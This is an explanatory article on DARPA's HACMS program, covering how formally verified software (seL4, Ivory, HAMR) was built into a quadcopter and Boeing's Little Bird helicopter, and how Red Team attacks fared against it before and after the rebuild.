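The team demonstrated the result in two flights. In each, the ground station commanded the quadcopter while a separate group, acting as attackers, tried to take over its telemetry and flight control. The attackers gained complete control when the quadcopter ran the original, unverified software. The same attacks failed against the verified software, and the quadcopter completed its mission.

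The two flights faced the same attacks and differed mainly in their software, so the comparison is clear. But these attacks had worked on the old software, so the second flight showed only that the team had removed those weaknesses. It could not show how the new software would hold up against attackers who studied it and looked for other weaknesses.

### The Red Team's proofs about Galois's code

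The Red Team also examined Ivory and Tower with formal tools. Draper Laboratory had built CspGen, which turns C code into a model in CSP, a mathematical language for describing concurrent processes. Oxford's model checker, FDR, could then check the model against a specification. Draper proved CspGen's core translation correct in about 2,500 lines of proof, but only for a simple teaching language, because a proof for C would have been too large a task.

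The test program, from Galois, had two threads that made an LED blink. Draper wrote simple models of the hardware pins and of the code that starts threads. The specification said that each thread switches its own pin on and off forever, and that the two threads' steps can mix in any order. The team generated C from the Ivory program, extracted a CSP model and used FDR to compare the model with the specification. The check passed, and Draper concluded that the program could behave only as specified.

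However, the assertion printed in Draper's report has its two sides in the opposite order. In FDR's notation, it checks that the program can do everything in the specification, not that it does nothing else. This may be only a mistake in the report. The specification also doesn't cover how long each blink lasts, and a program that blinks a light is much simpler than an autopilot.

Draper then studied Tower's rules for running tasks, using a formal description from Galois. It built a model that could represent programs with different numbers of threads and variables, and used FDR to check the model with the numbers from a few example programs. In those cases, the rules prevented deadlocks and race conditions. Draper left a proof for all Tower programs to future work.

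Analysts themselves found the only security flaw the study discovered, while preparing to model an early version of SMACCMPilot's communication components. They noticed that this version was open to a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Draper later showed that its tools could find the same attack, both in a model built by hand and in one that CspGen extracted from the C code. Ivory could not have prevented this flaw, because code can wrongly accept a replayed message without any memory error.

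### From Trusted Build to HAMR

DARPA's next program, CASE, replaced Trusted Build with HAMR, a code generator whose development Kansas State University leads. Besides the backward flow of information, Belt and colleagues list several practical problems with Trusted Build. It added a monitoring component for every connection, which multiplied the threads and made scheduling harder, and engineers had to set up each virtual machine by hand.

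HAMR uses shared memory to make connections one-way. The sender writes messages into a queue that the receiver can only read, and the receiver itself checks whether the sender overwrote a message during the read. HAMR allows only one sender per queue, because two senders could use the queue to pass information to each other. HAMR also gives each task a fixed time slot, which seL4 enforces.

The correctness of the generated code matters because there is so much of it. Belt and colleagues count 806 lines of application code in an example drone with nine threads, not including several components that another tool produced. HAMR's additions brought the total to 42,235 lines, and CAmkES then generated more.

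*Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes a check for the gap that Trusted Build had left. HAMR draws one graph of the information flows in the AADL model and another of those in the CAmkES description. An automatic solver then proves that the CAmkES description contains every flow in the model and no others. The proof covers these connections but not everything the generated code does. By then seL4 also had initialisation that Cofer and colleagues call "formally verified".

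Product engineers at Collins Aerospace with no background in formal methods then used the tools in a laboratory, with some help from the researchers, to add wireless tablets to the avionics of a CH-47F helicopter. Cofer and colleagues report that the engineers finished on time and within budget. The seL4 proofs did not yet cover the processors they used, so the project tested the method's usability more than its full assurance.

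### Rust, SysML v2 and Launched Effects

HAMR is now part of INSPECTA, the project Collins leads in DARPA's PROVERS program. Engineers can describe the system in SysML v2 instead of AADL, and HAMR generates Rust code for Microkit, a newer framework for building systems on seL4. It also translates the model's contracts into a form that Verus, a Rust verifier, can check against the finished code. On the quadcopter, Ivory did not check components against their contracts.

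The link from the model to the generated code still depends partly on people. Hatcliff, Robby and colleagues have a formal definition, more than 150 pages long, of how a modelled system should run, but they connect it to the code generator by "manual inspection" (*Model-based Development for seL4 Microkit/Rust with Integrated Formal Methods using HAMR*, 2025).

INSPECTA's main application is the mission computer for Launched Effects, a Collins line of small, expendable drones that launch from tubes. Cofer (2025) reports the first result in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*. Using a real mission computer and simulated aircraft, Collins ran its existing mission software, unchanged, in a Linux virtual machine on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission with several drones. Because seL4's multicore support was unfinished, the software was limited to one processor core,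 and two applications that did not fit ran in the simulator instead.

Cofer presents this as better security with no change to the source code. The benefit at this stage is small. Klein and colleagues had warned that moving a whole system into one virtual machine adds no security by itself, and that the gain comes from dividing the system up afterwards. But Collins plans to add firewalls, a monitor for suspicious behaviour and a separate virtual machine for new functions.

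In a 2026 seL4 Summit abstract, Ryan Barry of the verification company Proofcraft reports extending the kernel's security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors, including the parts of the kernel that support virtual machines. The quadcopter's proofs probably didn't cover this kind of configuration. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes continuing efforts to prove that seL4 can prevent timing channels, and a "long-unbridged" gap between the kernel's proofs and those of the programs that run on it.

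### Who is still involved

Collins Aerospace still leads, with Cofer as principal investigator. In July 2026 he described the company's work on PROVERS at *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), a CAV workshop in Lisbon. The seL4 Summit programme that September included a talk on HAMR.

The kernel group has split up. Gernot Heiser is still at the University of New South Wales, while Gerwin Klein and June Andronick are at Proofcraft. Both organisations belong to INSPECTA. Ihor Kuz moved to Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4.

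*Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation* (Hardin, 2025) does not list Galois, Boeing or the University of Minnesota as members of INSPECTA. Galois does have a looser connection to it, as *Protecting Safety-critical Software Intensive Systems From Malicious Action* (Hatcliff, Robby and Belt, 2025) names two Galois staff as collaborators. Michal Podhradsky, one of the SMACCM authors, was still at Galois in 2026 and presented a proof of an existing C Ethernet driver for seL4.

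## Boeing's Little Bird helicopter and the Red Team's tests

The Unmanned Little Bird is a version of the H-6, a light helicopter that is 32 feet long and weighs 4,700 pounds. It can fly a mission by itself, but on test flights it carries a safety pilot who can switch off the automation and take over. Boeing had designed it for safety rather than security.

### The original software

The mission computer ran Linux on an x86 processor, like those in ordinary PCs. Its software was a single large program of 87,000 lines of C++, which communicated with the ground station and handled navigation by camera. According to McKenna, the camera could lock on to a place on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter would then circle it. The camera software could therefore legitimately influence the aircraft's route, which made it a useful target for attackers.

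The flight computer had a PowerPC processor and ran 20,000 lines of C in a single loop that repeated 50 times a second. An Ethernet link joined the two computers.

### The first break-ins

By February 2013 the Red Team had taken control of every unmodified research vehicle in the program. Cofer and colleagues write that the quadcopter was "trivially" compromised in several ways. Its radio link was unencrypted, so attackers could hijack it. They could also overwhelm the aircraft with messages.

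The testers compromised the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in third-party components. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune to such attacks. The testers got into its computer system and then easily reached the flight computer. Klein and colleagues report that the testers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

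According to Draper Laboratory, testers from AIS, the firm that did most of the attacking, began by reading the manuals and design documents and watching each system at work. They then built their own model of the system, including guesses about where the builders had run short of time or resources, and searched those places first. After taking the software and hardware apart, they wrote a separate test for each suspected weakness. Some of the first findings fell outside the program's scope, and the rest guided the builders' work.

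### A retrofit in four steps

Boeing could not start from scratch, so its engineers converted the helicopter in stages. Klein and colleagues call this method a "seismic security retrofit" and explain it using a simplified version of the helicopter's mission computer. The term comes from John Launchbury, who succeeded Fisher as program manager and compared the method to strengthening an old building against earthquakes.

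The engineers first move the whole existing system, including Linux, into a virtual machine on seL4. This adds no security, because everything worth attacking is still inside the virtual machine. seL4 can stop an intruder from getting out, but a fault in the camera software still exposes the ground-station code. The step is useful only because it lets the engineers isolate parts of the system from each other later.

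They then split the system into partitions. In the example, one virtual machine holds the mission software and the link to the ground, another holds the camera software, and a small separate component gives both access to the network. The engineers follow the divisions of the old software where they can and keep the channels between partitions as narrow as possible. Smaller partitions limit how much of the system an intruder can reach, but they take more work to build and spend more time communicating.

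Next, the engineers rewrite the critical partitions to run directly on seL4, without Linux, which leaves an attacker much less code to attack. In the example, they replace the communication, encryption and mission software but leave the camera software in its Linux virtual machine, because rewriting it would take more effort than it was worth.

Finally, the engineers assess what an attacker could do from each part of the system. The network component is ordinary C code and may have bugs. But it carries only encrypted traffic, so an intruder there could tamper with packets but could not forge an authorised command. Klein and colleagues expect the camera's Linux system to have vulnerabilities. An intruder could not leave the camera's partition, but could send false data to the mission software through the permitted channel, so the mission software has to check whatever it receives from the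 camera.

### Three phases on the helicopter

In the first phase, the team modelled the mission computer's architecture in AADL and put the old software in a virtual machine on seL4. According to Trustworthy Systems, this arrangement was running on the helicopter's hardware in March 2014.

In the second phase, Boeing's engineers rewrote part of the mission software in Ivory. They also added components to authenticate messages and track how much control each ground station had. A more detailed AADL model let them generate code with Trusted Build. The helicopter flew with seL4 on its mission computer in July 2015.

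In the third phase, the engineers turned to the flight computer. They modelled its architecture and used Ivory to rewrite its input and output components and its outer control loop. An outer loop typically steers an aircraft along its route, while an inner loop keeps it stable. Cofer and colleagues do not list the inner loop among the rewritten parts.

In Defense One's *Pentagon To Launch Hacker Proof Helicopter Drone By 2018* (2015), Launchbury said that Boeing would finish replacing all of the aircraft's software before the program ended. Boeing told Defense One only that it would "enhance" the software it had developed. In the end, according to Cofer and colleagues, the team's technologies made up "the majority" of the helicopter's software. Launchbury also said that new code would replace nearly 100,000 lines, or 70% of the mission computer's software, before the 2015 flight. Cofer and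 colleagues give only 87,000 lines for the whole original program, so he may have been counting differently.

### Why VxWorks stayed

While HACMS was under way, Boeing's own Little Bird program moved the flight computer's software to VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system. The move doubled the code to about 40,000 lines. The hardware required a commercial system, so the team kept VxWorks and relied on the mission computer to shield it. Cofer and colleagues call this arrangement "not optimal" but acceptable.

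The argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the mission computer. In the first assessment, the testers had used this same route from one computer to the other. Ivory made parts of the flight software safer, but it could not correct a fault in VxWorks.

The mission computer may have a similar gap, because seL4's proofs covered only versions of ARMv7 and the original computer had an x86 processor. Neither the article by Klein and colleagues nor the team's paper mentions Boeing replacing that computer. If Boeing kept it, the helicopter flew a version of seL4 that the proofs did not cover. DARPA's statement that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in one partition would then be too strong, and the evidence for isolation on the helicopter would come more from the tests.

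### How much Boeing's engineers did

Cofer and colleagues write in their account of the helicopter that Boeing's engineers applied the technologies with some support from the researchers, but in their conclusion they write that the engineers carried out "all of the modification and re-engineering". Klein and colleagues say Boeing's engineers did "most" of it.

Boeing's engineers may have made "all" of the changes to the company's own code, since only they had access to the helicopter. "Most, with help" describes the whole job better, because the researchers also supplied the kernel, the language and the tools. None of these accounts gives the number of hours of help the engineers needed, so it is hard to judge how well they could have managed alone.

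### Tests between the phases

After the first phase, the testers mainly attacked the aircraft remotely. Later they also attacked from inside, starting in the camera partition, but according to DARPA's case study they could not get out of it.

Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* quotes Gernot Heiser after the second phase: "We basically stopped them". He said attackers could still compromise parts of the system, but the essential controls would remain intact. Avionics Magazine (2016) reported that the testers had not broken into anything developed by HACMS. Fisher writes that after the first assessment, the testers never managed to disrupt either re-engineered aircraft.

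Draper Laboratory, however, reports that the intermediate tests and regular work with the builders uncovered "many additional vulnerabilities", which the builders then removed. Its account also covers ground vehicles, and a vulnerability does not necessarily let an attacker disrupt a flight. But analysts found at least one in the air team's new code, a weakness to a replay attack in an early version of SMACCMPilot.

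### Two attacks in flight

In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew a routine mission around nearby hills while under attack. Klein and colleagues say it flew autonomously and the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA says two test pilots were on board and noticed no difference from the old software. The team made several flights, so the two accounts may describe different ones.

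The first attack came through a USB socket, which normally held a drive for recording flight data. A doctored maintenance device carried a virus into the data-logging software. On the original system, the virus could move from there to the camera software and order the camera to stow itself. The helicopter would then lose its camera guidance and have to abandon the mission.

On the rebuilt system, the data logger and the camera software each ran in its own partition with its own copy of Linux, and the flight-critical software was separate from both. The virus infected the data logger but got no further. The camera kept working and the mission continued.

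The second attack simulated a supplier delivering camera software that was already malicious. The testers again had administrator rights in the camera's virtual machine. Their software tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into simulated restricted airspace, but failed.

This was the harder test because the camera had a permitted channel to the mission software, and isolation alone cannot stop false data from travelling through such a channel. Cofer and colleagues do not explain whether the system blocked the attempt because the camera had no way to set waypoints, or because the mission software checked the camera's messages and rejected them.

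Both attacks started in onboard software, while the ground station was not compromised. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier defences deal with an attacker who has compromised either the ground station or part of the aircraft's software, but not both. They propose supplementing seL4's isolation with a monitor that watches the software as it runs.

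### The final assessment

Draper Laboratory's final report credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack". In the formally verified components they assessed in the last phase, the testers found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures, which are the kinds of error that Ivory and seL4 are designed to prevent. This is strong evidence that both work, especially as the testers had the source code. The result does not cover unverified software such as VxWorks and the camera's Linux.

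The testers still found vulnerabilities in the finished vehicles, of three kinds:

| Kind of weakness | What the testers found | Connection to SMACCM |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications that did not match what people wanted | An air vehicle broke its geofence, a boundary it is supposed to stay within. A ground vehicle could be made to hit obstacles, because its software had a poor model of how quickly it could brake. | The geofence violation almost certainly belongs to SMACCM, the program's air team. The collision does not. |
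| Communications | Nearly every critical weakness in the original vehicles had a critical counterpart in the new ones. | Probable, but the report names no vehicles. |
| Misuse of the tools | Non-expert users could believe they had stronger guarantees than the tools provided, and build an insecure system as a result. | Unclear. |

Software that satisfies its specification can still take an aircraft outside its geofence if the specification describes the boundary badly. Draper's report does not identify the aircraft involved in the geofence violation or explain how it happened. The detailed findings are in a separate vehicle assessment.

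Misuse of the tools may have involved either team. Boeing's engineers were new to formal methods, but the ground team was also building tools specifically for non-experts. Draper's finding qualifies the claim that ordinary engineers can use the technology, since an engineer may finish the job without realising that a guarantee does not apply.

The communications finding is the most serious. Draper Laboratory calls these vulnerabilities "unsurprising" because the program had left out so much of communications security. It does not count them against the tools, since none claimed to offer proven cryptographic protection. Draper recommends extending the proofs to communications. It also warns that a vehicle may remain "highly vulnerable" unless its builders apply the guarantees to every component that matters to its critical functions.

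This is hard to reconcile with Cofer and colleagues' statement that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered portions of either aircraft. The SMACCM team had rewritten the communication software on both. The quadcopter's original faults included two communications problems, hijacking and message flooding, so Draper's "nearly every" probably includes the air vehicles too.

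Both statements can be true if Cofer and colleagues left out weaknesses beyond the program's scope, such as flooding, which the team had assumed from the start it could not prevent. But their paper does not state this exception. It quotes the Red Team's praise at length, including the result on memory, arithmetic and isolation, and mentions none of the remaining weaknesses.

### What "unhackable" meant

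The press made much stronger claims than either team. Defense One promised an "unhackable" Little Bird by around the end of 2017, and Engadget and Fox News ran similar headlines, *The Pentagon wants unhackable drone helicopters by 2018* (2015) and *DARPA unveils hack proof drone*. Galois, which was part of the project, also calls SMACCMPilot "hack-proof" in *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*.

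Fisher was usually more careful. She says only that such a system is "much harder to hack into", although Big Think introduces her with the claim that there is now something hackers can't hack. She told Defense One that the helicopter could still crash because of a flaw it was delivered with, but that an outsider could not break in and make it do something it was not supposed to do.

That distinction works for a memory error, which lets an intruder take over a program, but less well for the weaknesses that remained. An attacker who exploits a badly specified geofence or replays a genuine command may cause harm without breaking into any component. Cofer and colleagues make a narrower claim at the start of their paper, that their methods produce software "provably secure against many classes of cyber-attack". The Red Team's results support this claim for the classes that the proofs address,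 such as memory corruption.

DARPA still says the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". In August 2021 it took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Air Force Magazine reports that this was the first time DARPA had invited the public to attack it. Nobody succeeded, and Gernot Heiser wrote in a 2021 announcement that seL4 had defeated the hackers "comprehensively". The result is encouraging, but the Red Team had already spent weeks on the aircraft with inside knowledge, and its list of remaining weaknesses is better evidence of where an attacker would look next.
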